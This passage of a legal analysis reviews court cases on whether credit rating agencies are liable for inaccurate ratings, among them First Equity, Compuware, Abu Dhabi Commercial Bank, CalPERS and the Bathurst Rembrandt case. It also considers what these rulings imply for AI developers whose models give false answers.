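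Robert Cornfeld, a client of the investment firm First Equity, had a large holding of Pan Am notes and wanted to know whether he would still receive accrued interest if Pan Am redeemed them shortly before an interest payment and he took shares instead. First Equity looked up the entry and concluded that he would, so Cornfeld and the firm both bought more notes. Under the actual terms, he would not. Cornfeld, who had invested more than $3 million, estimated his loss at over $228,000, and First Equity estimated its own at over $37,000.

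Whether a note pays interest is a question of fact, so S&P could hardly have won by calling the entry an opinion. The trial judge had ruled for S&P partly on First Amendment grounds, but the Second Circuit relied only on ordinary tort law. It started from a 1921 case in which a New York court refused to hold a stock ticker service liable to an investor for a false report, because anyone who saw the ticker could then have sued. S&P also published to a wide public. Even careful editors would make some mistakes when summarising thousands of documents, and each mistake could bring many claims, some of them fraudulent.

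The court added that subscribers knew the summaries were often only a starting point for research and could check the original documents. Subscribers could best decide whether checking was worthwhile, so they should bear the loss unless S&P knew that the entry was wrong. The court quoted S&P's printed notice that it did not guarantee accuracy, but based its decision on the size of the audience and the ease of checking.

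This left S&P with a commercial reason to be accurate, since subscribers could cancel, but no legal reason to do more than avoid statements it knew to be false. The ruling covers only readers who relied on a mistake, not people whom a publication defames.

### A client who paid for the rating

A borrower that hires a rating agency seems to have a better claim than a reader of the rating, because it has a contract. The software company Compuware paid Moody's $225,000 to rate the company and its $900 million credit line. In August 2002 Moody's cut both ratings by two levels, into junk, although Compuware had borrowed nothing on the line and held $270 million in cash. Moody's was worried about falling revenue and about Compuware's lawsuit against IBM, because more than 80% of Compuware's software revenue came from IBM-related products. Compuware sued for defamation and breach of contract.

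In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc.* (2007), all three judges on the Sixth Circuit panel rejected the defamation claim. They held that a rating is a "predictive opinion" that depends on a subjective weighing of factors. Compuware, which accepted that it was a public figure, also could not show actual malice in the rest of the report. Moody's had sent Compuware a draft, and the only factual correction Compuware requested was to remove the word "Tivoli" from IBM's name.

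Compuware also sued for breach of contract. Under Michigan law, contracts include an implied promise to do the work skilfully and carefully, and Compuware said Moody's had broken it. The majority required actual malice for this claim, which no federal appeals court had done before for breach of contract. It reasoned that Moody's had promised only to publish its opinion and had done so, that the implied promise of care was a negligence standard, and that the harm was to Compuware's reputation. In its view, Compuware was trying to bring a defamation claim without meeting the requirements of defamation law.

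Judge Rogers dissented on this point. He argued that the government imposes tort duties, whereas the parties to a contract accept their duties voluntarily and may give up rights that the state could not take from them. He gave the example of a public figure who pays a radio station to praise his cars. The announcer is supposed to say that they "don't waste gas", but carelessly says that they "don't last long". On the majority's reasoning, Rogers wrote, the public figure could not even get his money back.

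The majority replied that its ruling did not affect express promises, so the radio customer could sue if the station had promised him praise. Presumably a borrower could also ask for a written promise of care. Rogers would have left it to Moody's to write the implied duty out of the contract. His approach gives agencies more reason to be careful, since few borrowers are likely to win a special clause from an industry with so few firms. But even Rogers thought Compuware's case was weak, because the analysts appeared to have done the work they were paid for.

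### How far the protection reaches AI

Suppose a developer has a model write a credit outlook for every school district in the United States and posts them on a public website. The model writes that Jefferson County's outlook is negative because of continuing budget pressure. Under the Tenth Circuit's reasoning, the district could not prove that sentence false, so the developer would be protected even if the model's analysis was poor.

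As with Marsh's invented convictions, the result changes if the model adds a false claim about a past event, such as that the district missed a bond payment in 1991. The real district could not identify a specific false statement like that in Moody's comment.

The comparison also weakens when a chatbot answers one user privately. The outlook is as hard to disprove in a chat window as on a newswire, so that part of the opinion defence still applies. But the argument in *First Equity* against liability for factual mistakes depends on a wide readership. One wrong entry in Corporation Records could mislead thousands of people unknown to S&P, whereas a chatbot's answer initially goes to one person, who has often explained what they need it for. Developers can fairly reply that they produce a vast number of answers and that some errors are unavoidable, but a duty to each of many customers is still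 different from a duty to everyone who might read a single sentence.

The argument that users can check for themselves also depends on who the users are. S&P's subscribers were largely professionals who could read a prospectus, while someone may ask a chatbot about a lease because they cannot understand the lease themselves.

*First Equity* also involved a private answer. After the price of the notes fell, the firm telephoned an S&P editor to ask whether it had understood the entry correctly. According to the firm's record, he replied that if its summary was correct, "I'd go on that assumption". The Second Circuit held that, because of this condition, he had added nothing to the published text. The court did not say what would have happened if he had simply said yes, as a chatbot often does.

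The Supreme Court has also given less protection to reports with few readers. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting firm had falsely told five subscribers, in confidence, that a builder had filed for bankruptcy. The Court let the builder keep its presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. After 2008, judges drew a similar distinction when agencies had supplied ratings to selected investors.

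*Compuware* would probably help an AI developer least, because the Sixth Circuit expressly limited its ruling to contracts that concern only the publication of protected speech and to clients who complain of harm to their reputation. A business that pays for a model's answers is usually not paying for publication, and careless answers are more likely to lose it money than to harm its reputation.

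## Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, CalPERS and the S&P settlement: ratings sold to selected investors

The Jefferson County school district had not hired Moody's, which published its comment on the district's bonds to every subscriber of its news service. In the years before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies also earned large fees by rating investments they had helped banks design and that only large institutions could buy. When those investments collapsed, the agencies again argued that ratings were protected opinions, but this time several judges let the investors' claims go ahead.

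### What the agencies rated

A bank can pool thousands of home loans and sell investors the right to the repayments. It divides that right into slices and decides in advance which slice loses money first. Suppose a $100 million pool has a junior slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a senior slice of $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $4 million, the junior investors bear the whole loss. The senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. A rating agency could therefore give the senior slice its top grade even if many of the loans were risky. Whether that grade was justified depended on a model's estimate of how many loans would fail and how likely they were to fail at the same time.

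A structured investment vehicle (SIV) was a company that only borrowed and invested. It bought mortgage slices and other long-term debt, paid for them by selling its own shorter-term notes, and kept the difference in interest. It repaid old notes by selling new ones, so it needed investors to keep lending. The agencies rated these notes, often after rating the slices the SIV held.

The agencies also influenced the design of the products they rated. In the California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), a former S&P director, Jean-Baptiste Carelus, testified that S&P set requirements for what an SIV could hold and how much capital it needed, and that in practice an SIV that did not follow them would get no rating. According to the complaint in that case, an agency earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating a typical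 SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of the same size. Often the agency received its full fee only if the notes went on sale, and they would not sell without a high rating.

SIV assets grew from $173 billion to nearly $500 billion between 2005 and 2007. Financial firms created only 28 SIVs, and none survived.

### Why a small audience mattered

One SIV, Cheyne, launched in August 2005. Morgan Stanley arranged the deal, hired Moody's and S&P, and included their ratings in the sales documents it sent to potential buyers. Both agencies gave the senior notes their highest grade. In August 2007 Cheyne failed a test of its capital, and a receiver had to take over and sell its assets. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other institutions sued Morgan Stanley and the two agencies in New York.

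The agencies asked Judge Shira Scheindlin to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. In September 2009 she agreed that the First Amendment normally protects ratings because they are matters of public concern. Investors must then prove actual malice. But she held that an agency loses this protection when it distributes ratings "to a select group of investors rather than to the public at large", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009).

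Two federal trial courts had already reached similar conclusions, one of them in 1996. In the Enron litigation, however, a Texas judge applied the actual malice standard because the agencies had published their ratings nationally and Enron was one of the country's largest companies.

The distinction is not clear-cut. Law Journal Newsletters (2010) described the conclusion as "subject to question", and the agencies could object that they also posted SIV ratings on their websites and sent them to news services such as Reuters and Bloomberg. The group of eligible buyers was not very small either. In a later case, a California federal judge accepted that it might number in the thousands, whereas the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet* had gone to five subscribers. The better argument for Scheindlin's rule is that federal law barred the general public from buying these notes, so the public had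 little use for the ratings, although many of the eligible buyers were investing other people's pensions.

The ruling also helped the investors less than the headlines suggested. Scheindlin had dismissed all their claims against the agencies except fraud and aiding fraud, and fraud already requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly, which is close to actual malice. The rule helps a plaintiff who alleges only carelessness much more. Scheindlin had dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim in 2009 because federal courts then read a New York securities statute as barring it. New York's highest court rejected that reading in 2011, and she reinstated the claim in May 2012. In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), the agencies asked her to reverse that decision or permit an immediate appeal, but she refused to reconsider.

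That August, the Second Circuit held in a different case that investors could not bring this claim under New York law without alleging direct contact with the agency. So an agency may lose constitutional protection because its audience is small, without every reader gaining the right to sue it for carelessness.

### Ratings that the agency did not believe

After the 2009 ruling, a Moody's spokesman said the company hoped Scheindlin would revisit the First Amendment question "once the true facts are before it", according to Claims Journal (2009). By August 2012 the parties had produced millions of pages of documents, and the agencies asked for judgment on the fraud claims without a trial. They argued that their ratings were honestly held opinions.

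In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, Scheindlin (2012) considered when an opinion can be fraudulent. In 2009 she had written that a plaintiff could sue over an opinion if the speaker did not sincerely and reasonably hold it, "or if it is without basis in fact", and the investors relied on the word "or". But the Second Circuit had since ruled, in a case about a bank's estimate of its own goodwill, that a plaintiff must show both that the speaker misstated their belief and that the opinion was false or misleading about its subject. She applied that stricter rule.

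Under this rule, the statement "I think Jones lied" from *Milkovich* could be fraudulent only if Jones had not lied and the speaker did not think he had. Likewise, an agency that believes its rating has not committed fraud, even if the rating is badly wrong.

Some New York state judges had gone further and treated ratings as facts. One reasoned that calling them mere opinions would undermine the reliability that made them useful. Scheindlin described ratings as "fact-based opinions". In her view, an agency that issues a rating also represents that it has analysed data and reached a conclusion from it. If it knows that the rating has no factual foundation or reasoned analysis, it is stating an opinion it does not believe. This helps investors, who rarely find an analyst who privately thought that a security deserved a B but are more likely to find one who knew that nobody had done the analysis.

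The investors had evidence from inside the rating agencies. Before Cheyne launched, the lead Moody's analyst wrote that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions". He later admitted that he had not known the American mortgage securities market in detail, although the deal depended heavily on it. S&P's lead analyst wrote that he had trouble explaining the numbers "since there is no science behind it". S&P's former head of quantitative analysis for this kind of product called the rating method "totally inappropriate". In a 2007 instant message, an S&P employee joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", though it was unclear which deal she meant.

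Members of the rating committees testified that they had believed their ratings, and Moody's and S&P dismissed the messages as fragments taken out of context. That objection is fair for the joke, and some of the emails may show only that analysts were worried about a difficult task. Without deciding whom to believe, Scheindlin held that Cheyne's collapse did not prove the ratings wrong, but that a jury could infer from the documents and expert testimony that the agencies had issued them recklessly or without believing them.

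The agencies also pointed to the risk disclosures in the sales documents. Scheindlin answered that these came from Morgan Stanley and did not address the complaint. The investors knew that Cheyne could fail, but they alleged that the agencies had understated how likely this was and had falsely implied that they had done a detailed analysis. By the same reasoning, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not answer a claim that its developer had invented the testing behind a product's scores.

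Scheindlin dismissed the fraud claim against Morgan Stanley because buyers understood the ratings to be the agencies' opinions, even though the bank had put them in its own sales documents. She considered separately whether the bank had aided a fraud. A company that displays someone else's AI output might try a similar argument, but that argument would be weaker if the output appeared under the company's own name.

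The investors settled with Morgan Stanley and both agencies on April 26, 2013, two weeks before trial, according to Robbins Geller, the law firm that represented them.

The fraud rule penalises a firm that knows its model has no basis and sells the results anyway, but much of the proof comes from employees who were candid in writing. A firm could therefore reduce its risk by improving its model or by discouraging candid emails. Liability for recklessness limits the second strategy, because a firm cannot safely ignore an obvious problem. An AI developer would face the same choice about internal tests. Its employees hold no belief about each answer, so a plaintiff would probably have to show what they believed about the system, for example that its credit assessments had no data behind them.

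### CalPERS and superior knowledge

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the country's largest state pension fund, tried to hold the agencies liable for carelessness. Its outside managers had invested about $1.3 billion of its money in top-rated notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs. CalPERS lost almost $800 million, according to Bloomberg (2014). S&P replied that its ratings were opinions, not guarantees, and both agencies accused CalPERS of blaming them for decisions it had outsourced. CalPERS had indeed learned of the purchases only afterwards.

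The agencies used a California statute that lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on public issues. Once they showed that the suit concerned such speech, CalPERS had to produce enough evidence to show that it could win. In May 2014 the California Court of Appeal held that CalPERS had done so.

Negligent misrepresentation in California requires a false statement about a past or existing fact. Courts normally treat a prediction as an opinion, but they make an exception when the speaker "possesses or holds itself out as possessing superior knowledge" and the listener may reasonably rely on it. CalPERS argued that this exception covered the rating agencies. Jack Chen, a former Moody's credit officer, testified that SIVs existed in a "shroud of secrecy" and that even inside Moody's few people could see what they held. The judges concluded that the agencies had used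 information unavailable to the market, including to control how the SIVs were built.

The agencies reasonably replied that even an expert's prediction is still a prediction. The court answered that these ratings also described the present. The agencies monitored the SIVs continuously, charged a fee for it, and withdrew ratings that no longer fitted, so an investor could read an AAA rating as a claim about what the SIV currently held and how sound it was. This reasoning is the most vulnerable part of the decision, because nearly every forecast rests on some view of the present. It is easier to defend here because buyers could not inspect an SIV's portfolio, whereas anyone could look up the reasons Moody's gave for Jefferson County's outlook.

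CalPERS also had to show that the agencies had no reasonable ground for their ratings. The agencies recognised that a market crisis might stop SIVs from selling new notes, but assumed that the SIVs could then raise cash by selling their assets. CalPERS's expert, Ann Rutledge, formerly of Moody's, said no evidence or logic supported this assumption, because the same crisis would make the assets hard to sell, and 28 SIVs would be trying to sell them at the same time. A court can assess that kind of error without deciding what the right rating would have been.

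The audience also mattered to whether the agencies owed CalPERS a duty of care. Under California law, a professional owes this duty only if it knows with substantial certainty that a particular person or class will rely on its statement in a particular kind of transaction. It is not enough that someone might foreseeably read the statement. The agencies knew that the sales documents would display their ratings and that only certain institutions could buy the notes. In *First Equity*, by contrast, S&P could not have known who would consult its Pan Am entry or why.

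Moody's had explicitly warned on its subscription website that users "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision. The court held that the warnings did not address the allegation that the agencies had no reasonable basis for their ratings. It added that an investor loses only if its reliance was irrational given what it knew. The buyers could hardly have investigated for themselves, and the head of Moody's had told Congress that investors in such products did not have enough data for their own analysis. CalPERS's own rules also required minimum ratings before its managers could buy. In *First Equity*, the subscribers could have checked the original documents, which helps reconcile the two decisions.

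The judges left the First Amendment question open. They found the limited-audience cases persuasive but thought it too early to decide how public the SIV ratings had been. Earlier in the opinion, they had held that the ratings concerned an issue of public interest under the California statute. The two positions are consistent because, as the judges explained in a footnote, a defendant can qualify for the statute's early test without proving that the Constitution protects its speech.

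The agencies also invoked the federal law that bars the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings. The court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to abolish ordinary claims for negligent misrepresentation, so the law did not protect agencies from their customers' suits.

CalPERS settled with S&P for $125 million in 2015 and with Moody's for $130 million in 2016, so it never had to prove its case at trial. Together the settlements covered about a third of the losses it claimed.

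### The Sixth Circuit's opposite answer

Five Ohio public pension funds made similar allegations and lost in *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's Financial Services* (Judge Gibbons, 2012). Between 2005 and 2008 they had bought 308 mortgage-backed securities with top ratings. They estimated their losses at $457 million and sued for negligent misrepresentation and under Ohio's securities law. The Sixth Circuit, which had decided *Compuware* five years earlier, affirmed the dismissal.

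The court again treated ratings as predictions, so a security's later failure did not by itself show that its rating was false. The funds needed facts suggesting that the agencies had not believed the rating. Cahill, which represented S&P, reports in *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Claims Against The McGraw-Hill Companies* (2012) that the court held that general criticism did not support that inference about the securities in question.

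This is a serious objection to the California decision. If judges let investors sue whenever an expert can criticise the model, every financial crisis will produce suits against anyone who made a forecast beforehand, and agencies may respond by giving low ratings to be safe. The Sixth Circuit's approach also means courts don't have to decide how pessimistic a careful analyst should have been in 2006.

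Negligent misrepresentation exists to cover speakers who honestly believe something without good reason. If a plaintiff suing over an opinion must prove that the speaker didn't believe it, the claim becomes almost the same as fraud, and an agency whose analyst was careless but sincere owes its readers nothing. The California court avoided this problem by looking for factual claims within the rating.

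The cases differ partly because CalPERS had former insiders describing three SIVs and an expert who identified a particular mistake, while the Ohio funds challenged hundreds of securities at once. A claim that an AI model is generally prone to hallucination would probably resemble the Ohio complaint. A user would have a better chance with evidence that the developer knew the model had no usable data for one kind of question and sold it to answer such questions.

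### S&P's promises as puffery

In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P and its parent, McGraw-Hill, for up to $5 billion in civil penalties. It alleged that S&P had knowingly understated the risks of mortgage-related securities and defrauded investors, including federally insured banks. The department also relied on S&P's public promises that its ratings were independent and objective. This weakened the opinion defence, because a promise about how a company produces its opinions is not an opinion about a security.

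S&P replied that those promises were "puffery", the legal term for boasts so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on them, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. But whether a rating agency let its clients' business influence its ratings is a factual question that evidence can answer.

In July 2013, Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P. He called S&P's position "deeply and unavoidably troubling", according to Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*. S&P had also argued that its ratings could not have fooled the banks that issued the securities, because they had the same information and models. Carter asked whether S&P meant that its service added "absolutely zero material value as a predictor of creditworthiness", in a passage quoted by the law firm Cooley. The ruling was procedural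 and did not decide whether S&P had lied, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge OKs feds' $5B suit against Standard & Poor's* noted.

On February 3, 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, according to Law360's *United States of America v. McGraw-Hill Companies Inc et al*. That was more than S&P had earned from all its ratings in 2007, which a Senate memorandum quoted by Scheindlin put at $1.16 billion. The settlement also resolved suits by nineteen states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that the likely effect on its business with issuers had influenced decisions about updating one of its rating models. A penalty of that size gives a company a strong reason to keep its promises about independence, but less reason to make accurate forecasts, because the government's case depended on showing that S&P had been dishonest.

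### Advertising against the disclaimer

AI companies also advertise their products as reliable while warning users about relying on them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. A notice below the chat box said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms of use warned users not to treat its output as their only source of factual information.

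These statements do not contradict each other. Experts make mistakes, and a company can sell a useful product while being honest about its limits. S&P was in a worse position because it told customers that its ratings were objective and then told a judge that nobody should have believed that claim. A developer comes closer to S&P's position when it sells a model for research and then argues in court that no reasonable person would take its answers as fact.

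Altman's comparison might well count as puffery, because it is hard to say what would disprove it. But at the same launch OpenAI reported that, in its testing, GPT-5 with web search was about 45% less likely than its predecessor GPT-4o to make a factual error in an answer. A court could ask whether OpenAI had run that test and reported it accurately. If a company had made up such a figure, a notice about occasional mistakes would be no defence, just as the agencies' warnings did not rebut the claim that they had skipped the analysis.

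Even the vague boast could matter in California, because the exception that CalPERS used covers speakers who claim superior knowledge as well as those who have it. A company that compares its product to an expert is arguably making that claim. A user would still have to show that the company meant to influence a particular kind of transaction, which would be difficult for a general chatbot but much easier for a tool sold to lenders for judging loan applications.

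If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person could also use the advertising as evidence in a defamation case, because people who have heard a chatbot compared to an expert are more likely to take its answers as fact.

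## The Bathurst case in Australia: a court examines the model behind the opinion

The investors in the Abu Dhabi and CalPERS cases settled before trial, so no court ruled on whether the models behind the ratings were reasonable. In Australia, S&P went to trial. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales had bought notes that S&P had rated AAA, its highest grade, and in October 2008 they got back less than a tenth of their money. Corowa Shire lost $933,225.83 of the $1 million it had invested, as Sexton reports in *Rembrandt suit shines light inside S&P* (all sums here are in Australian dollars).

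Justice Jayne Jagot ruled for the councils in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012). It was apparently the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015).

### A bet that could grow after losses

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the notes in 2006 and sold them in Australia under the name Rembrandt. A witness called them "grotesquely complicated", and Jagot agreed. The bet underneath is easier to follow:

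1. The investors acted as insurers. They promised to pay out if any of about 250 large companies in Europe and North America defaulted, and collected a premium in return. Traders call the premium a spread and quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.
2. They could insure up to 15 times what they had invested. With $1 million in the notes, an investor insured $15 million of debt. At a spread of 36 basis points, that earned $54,000 a year.
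3. Every six months the notes closed their old contract, which had nearly five years left to run, and opened a new one at the market price. If the spread had meanwhile doubled to 72, closing the old contract cost the investor something like $250,000, because they had sold insurance at half the current price. But the new contract earned $108,000 a year.
4. After a loss, the notes raised their exposure, up to the limit of 15, to win the money back. ABN Amro compared this to a gambler who doubles the stake after losing and can usually "bet yourself out of the hole".
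5. If the notes earned enough within ten years, they stopped taking risk. If their value fell below 10% of the original investment, they closed and the investors received what was left.

The notes did well if spreads rose and then fell back towards their average, but badly if spreads rose and stayed high, as they did from the middle of 2007. The Rembrandt notes had been at the maximum exposure all along, so they could not raise their bets.

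### The inputs

To rate the notes, S&P had a computer generate about 100,000 random ten-year histories and counted how often the notes failed to pay. The notes could get an AAA rating only if they failed in less than 0.728% of the histories. The histories were random only within limits set by a few inputs that people chose.

ABN Amro had hired two former S&P employees and knew how the agency would test the notes. It worked out a set of inputs that let the notes pass and pressed S&P to adopt them. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had effectively "gamed" the model.

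The table lists the main inputs from Jagot's summary of her judgment and shows what happened to the rating when only one of them changed.

| Input | S&P's figure | What the evidence supported | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (how sharply spreads move) | 15% | A past average of about 28% | At 25%, no AAA |
| Long-term average spread | 40 basis points for one year, then 80 for nine | A past average of a little over 50, with recent spreads of 40 or less | With 40 for two years, no AAA |
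| Starting spread | 36 basis points | 31.85 when S&P rated the first Rembrandt notes, 29.40 for the second | At either actual figure, no AAA |
| Assumed gain at each six-monthly renewal | 7% | Defensible, but not cautious | With no gain, below BBB, which is junk |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% | Neither optimistic nor cautious | Not given |

The volatility figure came from ABN Amro, which told S&P in five written communications that the past average was 15%. S&P believed this and never calculated the average itself, although it could easily have done so. S&P had assumed 35% for another product tied to the same indices. Jagot found that if S&P had not made this mistake, it could not have rated the notes AAA on any rational basis.

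The choice of one year at 40 basis points was worse in a way, because S&P knew the AAA rating depended on it. Jagot could find no other reason for preferring one year to two.

The model also gave the notes better results when the long-term average spread was higher, although high spreads signal that investors expect more defaults. Larger premiums might explain this. But S&P's model did not raise the number of defaults when spreads rose, so a flaw in the model could also explain it. Jagot said that nobody could determine which explanation was right.

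Most of the councils' case concerned the second series of notes, Rembrandt 2006-3. S&P rated it on October 31, 2006 without running the model, because ABN Amro had described it as a copy of the first. By then S&P had decided that the volatility figure should be 25%. A senior analyst involved in the ratings called them "analytical bs at its worst" and wrote that they "had nothing to do with the model".

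Jagot largely accepted that modelling the next ten years requires judgment and that competent analysts will disagree. The experts on both sides had agreed that an agency could test such notes in many ways, as long as it considered both the conditions it expected and conditions that were exceptional but plausible. She therefore did not have to choose the best method or the correct grade, only to decide whether any reasonable agency could have reached AAA in the way S&P did. She described S&P's analysis as "fundamentally flawed, unreasonable and irrational in numerous respects", in a passage quoted by De Bruyne (2016) in *Liability of credit rating agencies*. The Jefferson County school district had lost because nobody could prove a negative outlook false, but arithmetic can settle whether an average is 15% or 28%.

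### An opinion that implies reasons

Jagot agreed with S&P that a rating is an opinion. As De Bruyne explains, she held that it is not a guarantee, a statement of fact, or advice about whether to invest. But this did not help S&P, because an expert who sells an opinion also implies something about how they formed it. In her view, the AAA rating conveyed that S&P thought the notes had an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, and had reached that view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. She found that both claims were false and that S&P knew it.

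Scheindlin had reasoned similarly in New York, but she was deciding a fraud claim, which fails if the agency believed its rating. Under Jagot's approach to negligence, an analyst who sincerely believed the rating but skipped an obvious check can still be liable. Australia has no First Amendment, so S&P could not demand proof of actual malice.

S&P, ABN Amro and the councils' adviser, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), appealed. LGFS had bought the notes and resold about $16 million of them to the councils. The Full Court, a panel of three judges, upheld the main findings in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* in June 2014. By then S&P accepted that the rating was flawed. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) reports that S&P instead argued that it owed no duty to investors it had never met. S&P said it published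 tens of thousands of opinions that almost anyone could read, and that a duty to all those readers would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

The judges answered that S&P did not need to know the investors' names. It knew that they would be the buyers of a single $40 million issue of notes with a minimum purchase of $500,000, so there could be no more than 80 of them. It also knew that ABN Amro was paying for the rating to show it to them. These facts distinguished the investors from the subscribers in *First Equity*. It also did not matter that the councils had no contract with S&P.

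S&P also argued that the councils should have protected themselves, but the judges held that neither the councils nor LGFS could "second-guess" the rating. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the judges as saying that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

Clarke and Edwards, of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, doubt that an English court would be so generous. They worry that investors could recover their losses without trying to assess the risk, and argue that someone who cannot assess a product should pay an adviser or buy something else. This argument is good against LGFS, a financial firm that also recovered money from S&P for the notes it had kept, but weaker against the councils, because they had an adviser, which relied on the same rating. The law firm CMS, in *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*,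 suggests that investors will find it much harder to establish a duty when they are sophisticated or the product is simple.

Jagot had divided the councils' losses equally between S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS. After the appeal, each was liable for the full amount, according to Investor Daily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014). An agency that expects to pay a third of the damages may decide that a careful check costs too much, but it has more reason to check if it may have to pay all of them.

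### Why the disclaimers failed

S&P had printed several disclaimers, and the judges asked what each one actually disclaimed.

S&P argued that the way its pre-sale report described the rating ruled out liability to anyone who relied on it. Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains that the Full Court did not think this wording affected the claim that S&P had reasonable grounds and had taken care. An investor can accept that a forecast may be wrong and still expect the forecaster to have checked the past average.

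In its letters about the ratings, S&P wrote that a rating was not "investment, financial or other advice" and that nobody could rely on it as such. The Full Court accepted this but found that it made no difference, because the councils had relied on the rating as an expert opinion on whether the notes would pay, not as advice to buy them.

The broadest disclaimer told investors not to use ratings when making investment decisions. Jagot thought this was inconsistent with the fact that issuers pay for ratings because investors will use them. Reading the disclaimer to exclude any duty of care would make the rating "futile", De Bruyne reports, since nobody would want an expert opinion that the expert was free to form carelessly. She added that an agency that wanted to exclude its liability would have to state this far more prominently.

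She did accept that disclaimers could have some effect. An agency does not know a buyer's circumstances, so it can reasonably warn that an AAA rating does not make a product suitable for them. The Rembrandt notes could lose much of their value before their ten-year term ended, which made them a poor choice for a council that might need its cash. S&P could properly leave that question of suitability to someone else.

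### The equivalent evidence about an AI model

The councils' experts could criticise the rating because S&P's analysts had chosen its inputs and written them down. Anyone with the model could change 15% to 25%, run it again and see that the rating was no longer AAA. Nobody can do that with a chatbot's statement that Colin Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, has a conviction for embezzlement. That statement comes from a very large number of numerical settings that the developer adjusted by training and no employee chose individually, so an expert could not point to one of them and call it careless.

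A plaintiff would have to look instead at the decisions people made about the system. Suppose a developer sells banks a tool that summarises loan applicants' finances. It tests the tool on 1,000 old applications and finds that it misstates debts in 2% of them overall, but in 15% of those from self-employed people. If the developer then sells the tool for all applicants without mentioning this, its position is much like that of S&P when it kept 15% volatility after deciding on 25%. A developer that ran no such test would not be safe either. S&P did not know the true volatility when it first rated the notes, and Jagot held that a competent agency would have calculated it. Not knowing can help a company under a fraud rule, but in *Bathurst* it was part of the carelessness.

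The way a developer tests its model could matter as much as the results. Trying several versions of a test and reporting only the one the model passes looks like choosing one year at 40 basis points because two years would not give the desired result. A developer might also train a model on questions very similar to those in a well-known test, as ABN Amro designed its notes around S&P's rating model. A developer that updates its model but relies on the old model's results is making the mistake S&P made when it treated the second Rembrandt series as a copy of the first.

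Complaints would be useful because they can be about a particular fault. Several potential investors asked ABN Amro whether S&P had allowed for the cost of companies being downgraded without defaulting, which it had not. ABN Amro decided not to raise the question with S&P, for fear of opening "a can of worms". If a bank reported that the lending tool invented missed payments and the developer did nothing, the next bank harmed by the same fault would have a strong argument that the developer had no reasonable grounds for selling the tool.

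Even with such evidence, a plaintiff has to connect the carelessness to the particular answer that caused the loss. This was easy in *Bathurst*, because correcting the volatility figure would have removed the AAA rating, which had been decisive for every council. But suppose proper testing would have reduced a chatbot's rate of false answers from 4% to 3%. Three quarters of the people it misled would probably have been misled anyway, so none of them can show that better testing would have prevented their loss. The plaintiff's position is much better if a careful developer would not have offered the tool for that purpose, because then there would have been no answer to rely on.

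A duty of care would also be harder to establish for a general chatbot than for the lending tool, as it would under California's rule, because the company seldom knows who will rely on an answer or for what purpose. Many users could also check the answer, as the employer could by looking up Marsh's court records, whereas the councils could not check an AAA rating. A notice telling users to verify answers would therefore carry more weight than S&P's disclaimers did, at least where users can realistically do so.

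## The Dodd-Frank Act: Congress removes the exemption and the market stops

By the time Jagot ruled against S&P in Australia, the US Congress had already tried to make rating agencies liable by statute. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, an overhaul of financial regulation, on July 21, 2010. Four of its provisions affect whether an agency can escape liability by calling its ratings opinions. Congress unintentionally halted public sales of a whole class of bonds with one of them, which is a single sentence long.

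### What Congress changed

Congress gave its reasons in Section 931. It found that rating agencies do work that is "fundamentally commercial in character", so the law should hold them liable on the same terms as auditors, securities analysts and investment bankers. (The findings are in the notes just before *§ 78o–8* of the U.S. Code.) The agencies preferred to compare themselves to the financial press, but the trial judge in the CalPERS case had rejected that comparison two months earlier, calling the rating of SIVs "an economic activity designed for a limited target", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

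Courts decide what the First Amendment protects, whatever Congress finds. The Supreme Court gives commercial speech weaker protection, but it mostly limits that category to speech that proposes a sale, such as advertising, and a rating doesn't quite fit. The comparison with auditors probably helps investors more, because auditors also sell professional judgments, and courts have long held them liable without giving them the protection newspapers get.

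Section 933 made two changes to securities fraud law. It applied the enforcement and penalty provisions of the Securities Exchange Act to rating agencies' statements in the same way as to those of auditors and analysts. It also provided that ratings "shall not be deemed forward-looking statements", although a rating is plainly a kind of forecast. The Act's safe harbour generally protects a company from private fraud suits over a forecast if the company attaches meaningful warnings to it. Because of Section 933, rating agencies cannot use such warnings to gain that protection for their ratings.

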